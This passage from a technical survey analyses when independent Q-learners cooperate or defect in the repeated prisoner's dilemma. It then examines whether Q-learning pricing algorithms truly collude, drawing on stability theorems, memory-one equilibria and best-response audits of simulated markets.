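If exploration is rare, the probability of this path doesn't depend on ε. The chance that learner 1 makes all of the next 16 explorations is 1 in 65,536. Leaving mutual defection is harder because a learner that cooperates alone earns 0. At α = 0.1, both learners have to explore cooperating in the same round four times to raise the value of cooperating from 0 to just above 1. At ε = 0.01, they explore cooperating together about once in 40,000 rounds. Between two such rounds, each learner cooperates alone about 200 times, which erases the gain from the first round.

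One can compare such paths with stochastic stability. A state consists of both learners' Q-values, and it is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the learners spend in it does not vanish as ε goes to zero.

Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, later published in *Games and Economic Behavior*, proves that mutual defection is the only stochastically stable state under epsilon-greedy exploration. This holds for every learning rate, even when the learners' rates differ. Xu and Zhao prove the same result for learners that discount future payoffs, in a class of games that includes price competition with many possible prices.

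The result depends on how the learners explore. Under logit exploration, which is another name for the smoothed best response with temperature τ, a learner rarely tries an action that it rates much lower than the other. If the gap is Δ, the probability is roughly e^(−Δ/τ) at low temperatures, so the probability of a whole sequence of explorations depends on the sum of the gaps. For two learners with the same learning rate and temperature, Dolgopolov proves that cooperation is the stable outcome as τ goes to zero if

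$$2\sum_{l=1}^{z}(P-q_l) < R-P, \qquad q_l=R-(1-\alpha)^{l-1}(R-S).$$

Here z is the number of joint explorations needed to leave mutual defection, and q_l is the value of cooperating before the l-th of them. The left side adds up the gaps both learners must overcome to start cooperating. The right side is the gap one cooperating learner must overcome to try defecting once. If the inequality is reversed, defection is stable.

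With the usual payoffs and α = 0.1, the left side is 4.63 and the right side is 2, so the learners end up defecting. If the payoff for mutual defection were 0.5 instead of 1, the right side would be 2.5. The left side would then be 2.26 at α = 0.05, so the learners would end up cooperating, and 2.69 at α = 0.04, so they would end up defecting. Slower learners need more joint explorations to leave defection, and Dolgopolov shows that a low enough learning rate always leads to defection.

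These theorems and Banchio and Mantegazza's don't contradict each other because they take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza fix the exploration rate and let the learning rate go to zero, which removes the random differences between the learners. Dolgopolov, like Xu and Zhao, fixes the learning rate and lets the exploration rate go to zero, so rare sequences of explorations by one learner have time to occur. A real run has a positive learning rate, a positive exploration rate and a finite length.

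That length can determine the observed outcome. In Xu and Zhao's simulations with α = 0.005 and ε = 0.00001, learners reached mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where defecting against a cooperator earns 3.87 and cooperating with one earns 3.74, but the time they needed rose sharply with g.

A high discount factor can slow learners down further. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a learner values defecting at 100 and cooperating at 50. If it cooperates with a defector, it earns 0, but its update target is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the value of cooperating rises. Exploration can therefore restore the value of a bad action. At g = 1.6, Xu and Zhao found that raising the discount factor slowed convergence only modestly when the learning rate α was 0.05, but sharply when it was 0.15. A higher learning rate always sped up convergence at g = 1.4, but at g = 1.6 and a discount factor of 0.99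 it slowed convergence over a range of rates.

### Updating the actions not taken

If separate fictitious opponents cause the cooperation, it should disappear when the learner evaluates both actions against the same opponent. In synchronous updating, the learner does this by updating the values of both actions after each round. For the action it did not take, it uses the payoff that action would have earned against the opponent's actual choice. The ordinary, asynchronous rule updates only the action taken.

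Let d be the value of defecting minus the value of cooperating. Under synchronous updating, d moves a fraction α of the way towards 0.5 when the opponent cooperates and towards 1 when the opponent defects, so it eventually becomes positive against any opponent, fixed or not. Two learners that each start with a value of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting have d = −2. At α = 0.1 they cooperate for 16 rounds and then switch to defecting together, as coupled learners do. They never return to cooperating, because each round of mutual defection now also lowers the value of cooperating.

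Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, compared synchronous and asynchronous updating in simulated price competition. In the version that Banchio and Mantegazza describe, two sellers with a unit cost of 2 choose among 100 prices between 0.01 and 10. The cheaper seller gets the whole market, and equal prices split it. The learners always choose their highest-rated price and give no weight to future profits, so concern for later rounds cannot explain high prices. Prices became competitive with synchronous updating but could come close to the monopoly level with asynchronous updating.

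Synchronous learners also need more information, since a seller has to know what it would have sold at every other price. We therefore can't tell from the comparison alone whether the extra information or the even updating matters. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory suggests that the updating does. In the limit of small steps, a learner that updates all its actions at the same rate learns its dominant strategy whatever the others do, provided every player keeps trying every action. At ε = 0.1, by contrast, an ordinary learner that prefers cooperating updates the value of cooperating 19 times as often as the value of defecting. Individual Q-learning evens out the rates by dividing each update by the action's probability, and it uses only the learner's own payoffs.

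Partial information can also help. Asker and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) that building simple economic reasoning into asynchronous learners changed their prices significantly. Conjeaud describes this reasoning in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) as knowing that demand falls as the price rises.

Xu and Zhao prove that synchronous updating leads to the equilibrium in their whole class of games, even without exploration. They also cite a counterexample outside that class. Decarolis and colleagues simulated second-price auctions with three unequal bidders, which have several equilibria, and found that synchronous updating made bidding less competitive.

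### Irrational, mistaken or neither

Cooperating learners without memory misjudge what defecting would earn in the current round. Banchio and Mantegazza describe this as an estimation error that simultaneous defections reinforce. The learners' policies are also not in equilibrium, because a learner without memory cannot punish a defection.

The learning rule, however, can still meet Bowling and Veloso's rationality criterion, which applies only when opponents settle on fixed strategies. A designer would also not necessarily gain by correcting the error. At ε = 0.1, coupled learners earn about 2.85 a round in Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation. If one designer switched to synchronous updating, that learner would learn to defect, the other would adapt, and both would earn about 1.08.

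Conjeaud studies designers who choose their learners' exploration rates strategically and care only about long-run average payoffs. If one learner never explores and the other does, both come to prefer defecting. With the usual payoffs and an exploration rate of 0.1, the learner that doesn't explore earns 1.125 a round, and the other earns 0.95 because it still cooperates in 5% of rounds. If neither explores, they settle on cooperation from some starting values, and from the rest they earn at least as much as under mutual defection. Not exploring is therefore an equilibrium choice, and Conjeaud proves that in every pure equilibrium both players earn more than they would by always defecting. In simulated price competition, Conjeaud also found an equilibrium in which both learners explored more than would have maximised their joint profit.

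"Learning error" therefore fairly describes the estimates, but calling the cooperation irrational would wrongly suggest that the designers should want to remove it. Conjeaud's designers can choose only how much a Q-learner explores, so the theorem does not show whether one of them would gain by using a different kind of algorithm.

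## The prisoner's dilemma between learners that remember one round

A learner that remembers the previous round can reward a rival for cooperating and punish it for defecting. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium of the repeated game, which is impossible between learners without memory. The learner can infer the rival's action from its own payoff, because its four possible payoffs are all different.

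### Three equilibria

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) studies two players who take turns learning. Each player finds its best response while the other's policy stays fixed, so its assumption that the opponent is stationary is correct at every step. Usui and Ueda look for policies that both players share when this process stops, by solving the learner's four-state MDP for each of the opponent's 16 deterministic policies. Meylahn and Janssen derived conditions for the equilibria in 2022.

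A shorter argument gives the same result. If the rival's policy is fixed and deterministic, all that matters to the learner about the current state is whether the rival is about to cooperate or to defect. Write V_C and V_D for the values of these two situations:

$$V_C=\max\{R+\gamma V(CC),\ T+\gamma V(DC)\},\qquad V_D=\max\{S+\gamma V(CD),\ P+\gamma V(DD)\}$$

The first letter in brackets is the learner's action and the second is the rival's. Each V on the right equals V_C or V_D, depending on what the rival does after that outcome. A best response therefore consists of one action for when the rival will cooperate and one for when it will defect.

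Now suppose both players use the same policy. If the best response is the same action whether the rival will cooperate or defect, the policy is to always cooperate or to always defect. Always cooperating is not an equilibrium, because defecting against a rival who always cooperates earns 0.5 more and has no consequences. Always defecting is an equilibrium at any discount factor. The best response cannot be the opposite of the rival's action, because after mutual cooperation both players are in the same state and must choose the same action.

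The remaining possibility is to match the rival's action. Cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile only if the rival keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation and defects after the learner has defected on it. A learner that matches the rival defects then too, so both players defect whenever their last actions differed. This leaves two policies, which differ only after mutual defection. Grim trigger defects there, and so cooperates only after mutual cooperation, while win-stay, lose-shift cooperates.

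Grim trigger is the permanent punishment considered earlier, so cooperation requires γ > (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.2 here. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes more mildly. Defecting on it earns T, then P for one round while both defect, and then R again. The gain of T − R has to be smaller than the discounted loss of R − P in the next round:

$$\gamma>\frac{T-R}{R-P}=\frac{0.5}{2}=0.25$$

Bertrand and colleagues state this condition correctly in their proposition, but elsewhere they print it with T − P in the numerator. That version cannot be right, because it would put the threshold above 1 in every prisoner's dilemma.

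At γ = 0.9, a learner facing each of the three policies has these Q-values:

| Rival's policy | Last round | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | any | 9 | 10 |
| Grim trigger | both cooperated | 30 | 12.5 |
| Grim trigger | anything else | 9 | 10 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | same action | 30 | 28.7 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | different actions | 25.2 | 28 |

The two cooperative equilibria, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, differ in how well players recover from mistakes. Suppose each player takes the wrong action in 5% of rounds, as an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 does. Two grim-trigger players return to cooperation only if both make a mistake in the same round, so they both cooperate in 2.5% of rounds. Two win-stay, lose-shift players usually recover after one round of mutual defection, and both cooperate in about 82% of rounds.

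With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is 1, so it is never an equilibrium. A player who defects gains 2 but loses 2 in the next round, which is the only round of punishment. Players who remember two rounds can punish for longer. If both players defect for two rounds after a deviation, cooperation is worthwhile when γ + γ² > 1, which requires γ above about 0.62. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) gives three examples of equilibria with two rounds of memory, some of them variants of grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. It also proves that they remain equilibria when the players learn with a longer memory.

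### Why tit-for-tat is missing

A tit-for-tat player cooperates whenever the learner cooperated in the previous round, regardless of its own last move. The learner's best action is therefore the same after mutual cooperation as after it cooperated and the opponent defected. But tit-for-tat cooperates in the first case and defects in the second, so it can be a best response to itself only if the learner is indifferent between the two actions. Usui and Ueda show that this requires both T + S = R + P and γ = (T − R)/(R − S). Here T + S is 3.5 and R + P is 4, so tit-for-tat is not a best response to itself.

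Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating can keep cooperating, and if they are patient enough, neither gains by defecting. But if one of them does defect, they take turns exploiting each other and average 1.75 a round, although either could restore cooperation by cooperating twice in a row. A Q-learner that explores will reach this state and learn to restore cooperation. By contrast, always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are all subgame-perfect equilibria, meaning that each is a best response after every possible history, including those that should not occur.

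### Where best responses lead

Learning can stop at an equilibrium, but perfect learners may never reach one. Drawing an arrow from each of the 16 policies to its best response gives what Meylahn and Schäfer call the individual best-response graph. A policy that is an equilibrium with itself points to itself, and two different policies that form an equilibrium point to each other.

With the payoffs here, γ = 0.9 and no exploration, successive best responses lead to always defect from 13 of the 16 policies. If player 2 starts with tit-for-tat, for example, player 1 learns to always cooperate, player 2 then learns to always defect, and player 1 does the same. Win-stay, lose-shift can be reached only from itself and from the policy that does the opposite in every state, and grim trigger only from itself. No two different policies are best responses to each other. Learners who took turns finding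 exact best responses would therefore usually end up defecting, even though γ is far above the thresholds for both cooperative equilibria.

Real Q-learners update one Q-table entry at a time and pass through policies that are not best responses to any policy their opponent has played. This can lead them to cooperate.

### From defection to cooperation with one shared table

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learning can lead from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. In their model, both players choose their actions from a single Q-table, which is updated with player 1's experience. Player 2 reads the state from its own perspective.

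The mechanism is easiest to follow without exploration. Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and the last round was mutual defection. After mutual defection, the starting values are 15 for cooperating and 20 for defecting. After mutual cooperation, they are 25 for cooperating and 28 for defecting. Defecting also starts with the higher value in the other two states.

| Rounds | Policy | What the players do | Value that changes the policy |
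|---|---|---|---|
| 1–69 | always defect | defect | defecting after mutual defection falls from 20 to just below 15 |
| 70–75 | lose-shift | both cooperate, both defect, and so on | defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 28 to 24.9 |
| 76 onwards | win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate | none; cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 25 towards 30 |

Lose-shift, the policy of cooperating only after mutual defection, is not an equilibrium, since the best response to it is to always defect. The players stop always defecting because permanent mutual defection is worth only 10, while cooperating still has its initial value of 15. Cooperating against a player who always defects is worth only 9, but the players never test this because their shared table makes both switch in the same round.

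The theorem requires particular starting values. The value of cooperating after mutual defection must start above P/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, or the players never stop defecting. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between (P + γR)/(1 − γ²), about 19.5, and R/(1 − γ), which is 30. The lower limit is the value of defecting after mutual cooperation when the players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If the starting value is below that limit, they alternate forever and average 2 a round. The theorem also assumes that the value of cooperating after mutual defection starts below 19.5, and that the value of defecting after mutual defection starts below that of cooperating after mutual cooperation.

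Instead of setting the starting values by hand, a designer can first train the table against a random opponent, as Bertrand and colleagues suggest. With the payoffs here, this gives 22.5 for defecting and 21.75 for cooperating in every state, so the learner starts out always defecting. One of these values breaks the 19.5 limit, but the players still follow the same path and reach win-stay, lose-shift after 21 rounds.

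### What sharing a table does

Two learners with separate but identical starting tables follow the same path as long as neither explores, because both see the same thing after mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If one of them explores or they start with different values, they can hold any of 256 pairs of policies, including pairs in which one has learned to cooperate and the other exploits it. Players who share a table always have the same policy, so only 16 pairs are possible. If one learns to cooperate after mutual defection, the other's policy changes at the same moment.

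The theorem therefore applies only when a learner plays against a copy of itself, so it does not cover independent learners. Bertrand and colleagues call this restriction the major limitation of their analysis and say that their proofs currently depend on it.

Their second theorem adds exploration to the shared table. If the exploration rate and the learning rate are small enough, the players reach a cooperative policy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The theorem defines a cooperative policy as either the win-stay, lose-shift policy or the lose-shift policy, so its conclusion is weaker than the summary that the players learn win-stay, lose-shift.

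The proof shows that few exploratory rounds occur, and that a few cannot divert the players from the path without exploration. Its estimate is cautious. The probability that at most k of T rounds contain exploration is at least

$$1-2^{T}(2\varepsilon)^{k+1},$$

where ε is the probability of taking the lower-rated action. For 75 rounds and k = 5, this is above zero only if ε is below about 0.00009.

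The simulated players cooperated at much higher exploration rates. Bertrand and colleagues used the investment game with g = 1.8, where the payoffs are T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8, and a discount factor of 0.6. They ran each combination of α and ε 100 times for 2,000 rounds from optimistic starting values. Cooperation was likely when α and ε were both small, and no run reached it at ε = 0.2.

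They say the failure at ε = 0.2 occurs because exploration has removed win-stay, lose-shift as a solution. By their own formulas, though, it remains a solution until ε reaches about 0.26. At ε = 0.2, exploration has reduced the advantage of cooperating over defecting after mutual cooperation to only 0.12, so small fluctuations in the Q-values can reverse the order. For two players who always defect, the advantage of defecting over cooperating is 0.2.

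Bertrand and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a small neural network. It played a random opponent for 500 iterations and then a copy of itself, while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. The network also reached win-stay, lose-shift, but by a different route. It first learned to cooperate after rounds in which the players' actions had differed, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation. It began to defect after differing actions only at around iteration 6,000, and this punishment is what makes the policy an equilibrium. The experiment extends the result to another kind of learner, but the main restriction remains because this network also played itself.

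### Separate learners that never stop exploring

Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2023 study of separate learners by Barfuss and Meylahn, in which the players move between several policies but on average mostly play win-stay, lose-shift. Barfuss and Meylahn used a batched version of Q-learning, in which a learner gathers experience over many rounds before updating its table. They found that random fluctuations in learning can promote cooperation. Meylahn later analysed how likely learners using a batched version are to reach each equilibrium from different starting points.

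Meylahn and Schäfer study ordinary Q-learners, each with its own table, whose learning and exploration rates stay constant. Such learners never settle permanently. The proof outlined earlier, in which a player happens to behave for a while as if it were following another policy, shows that if the learning rate is small enough, the learners visit certain pairs of policies infinitely often, whatever their starting values. These are all the pairs in which each policy is a best response to some policy, though not necessarily to the other one in the pair. For the payoffs here, at γ = 0.9 and a small exploration rate, seven of the 16 policies are best responses to some policy, which makes 49 pairs. These include mutual always defect and mutual win-stay, lose-shift.

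"Small enough" is very small in the proof. With payoffs scaled so that S = 0 and T = 1, the critical learning rate is

$$\alpha_c=\frac{2D^2(1-\gamma)^2}{D^2(1-\gamma)^2+4096\,\gamma^2},$$

where D is the smallest gap between the values of the two actions in any state, against any rival policy. D cannot exceed 1, so at γ = 0.55 the critical rate is at most 0.0003, and it falls as γ rises. The main simulations use discount factors of at least 0.55 and learning rates of at least 0.1, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

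The theorem also doesn't determine what share of time the learners spend in each pair. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that these shares converge to the same numbers from every starting point. Their simulations support the conjecture, but proving it by the route they describe would require verifying a smoothness condition on the random process, and it is unclear whether that condition holds.

### Comparing the stability of cooperation and defection

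To predict which policies the learners use most of the time, Meylahn and Schäfer return to the idealised learner that treats its rival's current policy as fixed. They solve its MDP at each equilibrium and find the state where the two actions are closest in value. A fluctuation in the Q-values is most likely to change the policy in that state, so they use the gap between the two values there to measure the equilibrium's stability.

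In the table of Q-values at γ = 0.9, the smallest gap is 1.3 for win-stay, lose-shift and 1 for always defect, which makes cooperation the more stable of the two. The table assumes that nobody explores. With exploration at ε = 0.1, the gaps become 0.87 and 0.98, and defection is more stable. In general, win-stay, lose-shift has the larger gap if the discount factor is above

$$\gamma_c=\frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,[\,2(R-P)+\varepsilon(P+S-R-T)\,]}.$$

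| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium (no exploration) | More stable than defection, ε near 0 | More stable than defection, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, 3, 1, 0 | γ above 0.25 | γ above 0.75 | γ above 0.97 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0 | γ above 0.29 | γ above 0.43 | γ above 0.54 |

Cooperation can thus be an equilibrium over a wide range of discount factors while the learners still end up defecting over most of that range. The payoff for mutual defection strongly affects whether they do. In the second game this payoff is low, so when both players are defecting, either one loses little by occasionally cooperating, and the learners leave defection more easily.

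This criterion is a heuristic. It compares only how large a fluctuation has to be, assumes that fluctuations are about equally large in every equilibrium, and leaves out the learning rate. Meylahn and Schäfer checked it against simulations of 13,680 parameter settings, with learning and exploration rates of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85, and 380 combinations of R and P. For each setting, they ran ten pairs of learners from different starting values for 200 million rounds. They chose these ranges because, with lower rates or a higher discount factor, the results often still depended on the starting values after 200 million rounds.

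They scored the predictions with the macro F1 score, which counts both false alarms and missed cases and gives equal weight to cooperation and defection. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95. Moving the boundary in either direction lowered the score. It fell to 0.82 at learning and exploration rates of 0.025, which were outside the chosen range.

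These scores depend on what counts as cooperation. The highest, about 0.95, is for predicting whether mutual defection takes up at least half of all rounds. The score for predicting whether mutual cooperation takes up at least half is only 0.6 to 0.7. Near the boundary and on its cooperative side, the learners spend a considerable share of rounds with one cooperating and the other defecting, and they divide the two roles about equally. The score is 0.7 to 0.9 when cooperation is measured against the amount that two win-stay, lose-shift players with the same exploration rate would achieve. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore interpret the formula as marking where defection stops dominating, not where full cooperation begins.

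Grim trigger was almost absent from the simulations. Two policies that are not equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma appeared often, especially when R was close to T: always cooperate, and lose-shift, the intermediate step on Bertrand and colleagues' path. On average, the learners spent 77% to 90% of the time at one of the three equilibria or with both using one of these two policies, depending on the learning and exploration rates. They spent the rest in other pairs of policies, including pairs in which their policies differed.

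When these learners play win-stay, lose-shift, each is best responding to the other, so their cooperation is rational in the equilibrium sense, unlike cooperation that comes from coupling between learners without memory. Meylahn and Schäfer still do not call the outcome collusion, because that would also require showing that firms have an incentive to use the algorithm.

### Which payoffs learners can reach

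One round of memory gives only a few equilibria. The folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved for discounted games in 1986, describes what longer memories allow. If players are patient enough, under mild conditions almost any pair of average payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that the players' actions can produce it and that each player gets more than the minimum the other can hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, since a rival can always defect. Players could alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which player 2 exploits player 1. Player 1 would average 1.5 and player 2 3.25, and player 1 would accept this because refusing would bring only 1 a round.

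*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a learner's memory determines the outcome at least as much as its learning rule does. Memory does determine which equilibria exist, but Meylahn and Schäfer's learners all have the same memory, and their exploration rate can determine whether they mostly cooperate or mostly defect.

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) shows that sufficiently patient players with a finite memory can get arbitrarily close to any of the folk theorem's payoffs in a strict equilibrium, where every deviation causes a loss. It also proves that independent Q-learners can sustain each of these equilibria. If their Q-values start close enough to those of the equilibrium and their learning rates are small enough, then with high probability their highest-rated actions remain those of the equilibrium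 forever. Their discounted payoffs are also close to the equilibrium payoffs. A similar result holds for learners that adjust their policies directly in the direction of higher payoffs.

The proof again relies on the gap between the best and the second-best action. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that if the smallest gap is ξ and the Q-values start within ξ/4 of their correct values, they stay within ξ/2 of them, so the order of the actions never changes. An exploratory move by a rival distorts a learner's estimate, but the next visits to the same state correct it, provided that a second exploratory move does not come too soon.

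To make this likely, the proof assumes that each learner explores with a decreasing probability, c/t in round t, and that the same constant c scales its learning rates. For win-stay, lose-shift at γ = 0.9, where the smallest gap is 1.3, the proof requires c to be about 0.00001 for a 95% guarantee. The chance that either learner explores in the first million rounds is then below one in a thousand, and a million updates of a single Q-value would correct only about 0.01% of its error. Larger values of c may work, but the proved guarantee applies to learners that start at an equilibrium and barely learn.

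Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that collusion is an inherent feature of learning by several agents. Their theorem supports the narrower claim that learners can stay at a collusive equilibrium once they are near it. It does not show that learners will get there from ordinary starting values, and they leave for future work the question of how large a region leads to each equilibrium. The theorem also applies to always defect, which is a strict equilibrium too, and to the lopsided outcome in which player 1 earns less than half as much as player 2, so a designer cannot use it to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

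## Two pricing algorithms that learn to charge high prices

Two sellers who set prices repeatedly face a problem like the prisoner's dilemma, but with more than two actions. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can earn more for a round by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learners set prices in a simulated market until their policies stopped changing. The learners ended up charging far more than the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the two had learned to collude, with each keeping its price high because the other would punish a cut. If so, each learner's final policy should be a best response to the other's. Anyone with the two Q-tables can check this exactly, because the final policies are fixed.

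### The market and the learners

Each seller has a unit cost of 1. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. In the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, both sellers charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. Their joint profit is highest if both charge 1.93, the monopoly price, which earns each of them 0.338.

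The learners choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remember both prices from the previous round, so each learner has 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor is 0.95, and the Q-values start at the payoffs a learner would get against a rival that picks prices at random. In round t, a learner picks a random price with probability e^(−βt). In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the learning rate was 0.15 and β was 0.000004, so this probability was 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. They trained 1,000 pairs, each until neither learner's highest-rated price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds.

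The profit gain measures where profit falls between the Nash equilibrium's profit (0%) and the monopoly profit (100%). It averaged 85% in this setting and ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and β. In 64% of the pairs, both prices eventually became constant. In the rest they cycled, mostly with a period of two rounds. With three sellers the profit gain fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

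### The case for learned punishment

High prices alone do not show that learners punish each other. Learners without memory can also end up cooperating, because their estimates for different actions come from different rounds. Calvano and colleagues therefore first trained learners that could not collude in equilibrium, either because they had no memory or because they gave no weight to future profits. These learners priced close to competitively. High prices appeared only when learners had the memory needed to punish and gave weight to the future profits they would lose if punished.

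Next, the researchers stopped the learning, forced one seller to undercut the other for a single round, and then let both follow their learned policies again. For example, if both charge 1.78, each earns 0.322 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.62 earns 0.354 in that round. In the next round, the other seller cuts its price to about 1.54, and both prices then climb back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The first seller's cut lowers its total discounted profit by 3–4%. More than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

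They also found that after a small forced price cut, both sellers' prices fell below the reduced price before recovering. They argue that this makes sense as a punishment, and that a system simply drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to do it. Across the parameter settings, harsher price wars went with higher profits (correlation 0.76).

Finally, Calvano and colleagues compared each learner's policy with the best response to its rival's final policy. In 50.5% of the runs, both learners were best responding in the states that play reached, and they counted these runs as Nash equilibria. The average loss from not best responding was 0.2% in those states and 1.8% across all 225 states. They concluded that even a very smart opponent could gain little by exploiting a trained learner.

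### Solving the problem against a frozen rival

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this conclusion in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of learners in the same market for two million rounds each and then froze the policies. A frozen rival reacts only to the previous round's prices, which the learner sees, so the learner's problem is a Markov decision process with 225 states. They solved this problem exactly for every learner.

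They first reproduced the original results. Their index measures prices instead of profits, with 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, and it averaged 0.67. This corresponds to a price of about 1.78 and, if both sellers charge it, a profit gain of about 87%. When they forced one seller to undercut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and undercutting was unprofitable in 92% of them.

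However, the best policy against the frozen rival earned 17.5% more on average than the learner's own policy, and in one case 94% more. Only 124 of the 2,048 learners were playing an exact best response, and only one pair consisted of two such learners.

When two sellers both charge 1.78, undercutting raises a seller's profit by about 10% in a round, so undercutting alone could not produce a gain of 17.5%, even if the rival never reacted. To gain that much, a seller also has to lead its rival into charging more than 1.78 in some rounds. A seller that knows how its rival reacts can therefore use those reactions to raise its profit, although they may also lower it.

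### One step or a whole plan

These results seem to contradict the 50.5% of runs that Calvano and colleagues counted as Nash equilibria. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to how much each check lets a learner deviate. As they read the 2020 procedure, the learner may change its price in one step and then follows its learned policy again. A full best response may also change the price in every later round.

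The difference can matter even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose γ = 0.2, the learner's policy is always to cooperate, and its rival cooperates except in the round after the learner has defected on it. Both then cooperate in every round. If the learner defects once and then returns to its policy, it gains 0.5 in the first round and loses 3 in the next, when it cooperates while the rival defects. That loss is 0.6 after discounting, so the deviation lowers the learner's discounted payoff. If the learner also defects while the rival punishes it, it loses only 2 in that round, or 0.4 after discounting, so the deviation raises its discounted payoff.

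A policy is a best response if no one-step change is profitable in any state. Checking only the states that play reaches does not establish this, because the learner may respond badly in the states that a deviation leads to. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations for the true Q-values. This is consistent with a test of one-step changes, since the equations for a full best response contain a max and are not linear. Their figure of 1.8% for all states also leaves room for large gains. At a discount factor of 0.95, correcting a 1.8% loss in every round could add up to about 20 times as much, or 36%.

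| Check on the final policies | 2020 experiment | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Play returns to the usual prices from every state | 92% of pairs | 89% |
| Undercutting for one round does not pay | over 95% of cuts | 92% of pairs |
| Both learners pass the check on the path | 50.5% of pairs | not reported |
| Both learners play a full best response | not reported | 0.1% (one pair) |

Training also differed in the audit, where each pair learned for a fixed number of rounds and play restarted from a random state every 10,000 rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original rule, without restarts and until the policies were stable. Undercutting for one round was not profitable in any of the five, but the best response still earned 10.4% more on average. The original rule therefore does not remove the gain, but five pairs are too few to tell how much of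 the drop from 17.5% is due to the training, or how often learners trained this way reach a full equilibrium.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

The learners miss these gains because both stop exploring on the same schedule, so the rival becomes predictable only when the learner has almost stopped exploring. Once the rival has stopped learning, Q-learning would find the gains if it kept trying every action in every state.

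A rough calculation with the 2020 settings shows which deviations a learner still tests. Suppose a pair has settled on constant prices after a million rounds. In the rest of the run, each learner explores about 4,600 more times, so it tries every other price about 300 times from the usual state. This is enough to learn how much profit it loses from a single price cut. After each departure, play takes about five rounds to return to the settled prices. Across all these returns, the learner explores only about 400 times, spread over more than 3,000 Q-values. It never tries most two-step plans after the rival has settled, so its estimates for them date from when the rival still behaved differently.

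Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the learners are in a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player best responds to its beliefs about the others, and these beliefs agree with everything it observes during equilibrium play. The beliefs may still be wrong about how the others would respond to a move that nobody makes, so the outcome may not be a Nash equilibrium.

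In a simple example, two learners without memory cooperate forever because neither explores, so neither discovers that defecting gives a higher payoff. The pricing learners have learned much more, since they have found that a single price cut is unprofitable, but they misjudge longer plans. The fictitious opponent reflected in a learner's table behaves like the real rival along the usual path and in the rounds after a single departure, but may behave differently elsewhere.

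Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer this as an interpretation and do not prove it. The Q-values away from the path may not fit any single opponent, in which case the learner has no consistent belief.

### Price rises and new partners

Epivent and Lambin found that in this market a price war follows a price rise as well as a price cut, whereas a punishment should follow a cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this finding. When they forced one seller up to the monopoly price for a round, the other lowered its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and both then returned to their usual prices.

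One plausible reason is that the learners react to any unfamiliar state with a low price. Much of what they know about such states comes from early training, when their rival priced almost at random. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) calculates that the best price against a random rival is about 1.58. This explanation would also weaken the argument based on sellers responding to a small price cut with an even lower price. A Q-table treats prices as unrelated labels, so the path back to the usual prices need not be smooth.

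But a price war after a rise does not rule out collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion*, a reply to their critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) point out that grim trigger also punishes price rises, although they find it puzzling that learners would acquire this habit by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that an equilibrium may contain such a reaction. They also find that 89% of pairs end at the same prices from any starting state, but this does not rule out collusion either. Two players who use win-stay, lose-shift also return to cooperation from every state, and they are in equilibrium. So neither the price war nor the return to the same prices can settle whether the algorithms collude, but the best-response calculation can.

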